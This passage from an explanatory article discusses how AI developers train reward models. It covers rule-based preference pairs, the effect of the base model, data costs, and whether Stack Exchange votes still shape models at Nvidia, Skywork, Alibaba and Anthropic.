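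Rules can also generate training pairs, as a direct alternative to votes. Lambert describes a method for instructions such as "respond in all lowercase". The model answers once with the constraint in its prompt and once without, and the answer that follows the constraint becomes the preferred one. A few lines of code can check the label, so labeling takes almost no effort and is almost always right. He notes that in narrow domains, such pairs can work better than pairs that a person has judged for quality.

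Reward models are still needed where no rule applies, as both the Nvidia and Skywork teams point out. Nvidia's example is a request for an engaging story. Preference-model pretraining has a mixed record in such areas, and Wang and colleagues at Alibaba expect more from better annotation than from more votes. But they also argue that a model learns more from the choices people naturally make than from labels people produce on purpose, which is an argument for forum data.

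The starting networks have also changed, though none of the developers gives this as a reason. Anthropic began with language models that had not been trained on comparisons. Nvidia began with a Llama model that Meta had already tuned for conversation, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such a network has already learned a good deal about what people like, which is what the pretraining stage was meant to teach.

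Nvidia's results suggest that the choice of base model can matter a lot. Its previous reward model, built on Llama 3.1, scored 70.7% on RM-Bench, while the newer Llama 3.3 scored 77.3% after training on the preference data from that earlier project. Other details of training may have changed too, but the gain is larger than the average gain from pretraining on votes in any of Alibaba's fine-tuning experiments. The earlier project had also found a small benefit from training on ratings before preferences, but the main description of the HelpSteer3 models includes no such step. A developer may therefore drop a stage that helped slightly once a better base model is available.

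Some developers still have a financial reason to keep the stage. Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at about $500,000 and says that much of the first batches is thrown away. Vendors also prefer well-known customers with large budgets. A small group in a field with few labels is in much the same position as Anthropic was in 2021, except that it can now have a language model label pairs, as the music researchers did.

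### Silence in a report

Most of the evidence for the third group is that a report doesn't mention the stage. How much this shows depends on what the report does describe. *HelpSteer3-Preference* names the public model that the reward model starts from, the loss and the data, so an unmentioned stage with millions of pairs is unlikely. The same is true of *T-pro 2.0*, although it doesn't give the number of pairs. If a developer says only that it trained a reward model on "human preference data", the omission is very weak evidence. Alibaba, for example, has published nothing about the size or origin of its in-house data.

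A second difficulty is that the Nvidia and Skywork papers are about datasets. The cleanest way to test a dataset is to train a standard model on it with a standard loss. A pretraining stage would have made it harder to tell how much of the result came from the new data. Leaving it out was good experimental practice, and is weak evidence of how the same companies train their products.

High scores without the stage are stronger evidence, but they prove only that a reward model can reach the top of the benchmarks without pretraining on votes. On the Chatbot Arena preferences in PPE, Skywork's Qwen3-based model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.6%, while Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model, trained on votes and then on 800,000 more pairs, scored 68.9%. The protocols differ, so the gap is only approximate. Nobody has trained the Skywork model with a first stage on votes, so we don't know what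 it would have gained.

The published record is thinnest for the companies whose assistants most people use. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of modern training, and notes that contracts with vendors often restrict what a developer may publish. Anthropic's 2022 paper is unusually complete, but it describes models more than four years old. Neither that paper nor the lack of later disclosure shows whether today's Claude models depend on Stack Exchange votes.

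Stack Exchange votes can also influence a reward model indirectly, through the model it was built from. Alibaba used a reward model pretrained on Stack Exchange to train a version of QwQ-32B. If it did the same for any of the Qwen models that other developers build on, those developers' models inherit some of the voters' preferences. T-Tech built its reward model from Qwen3-32B. It is unclear from either company's report whether Qwen3-32B was trained this way, and T-Tech may have no way of knowing.
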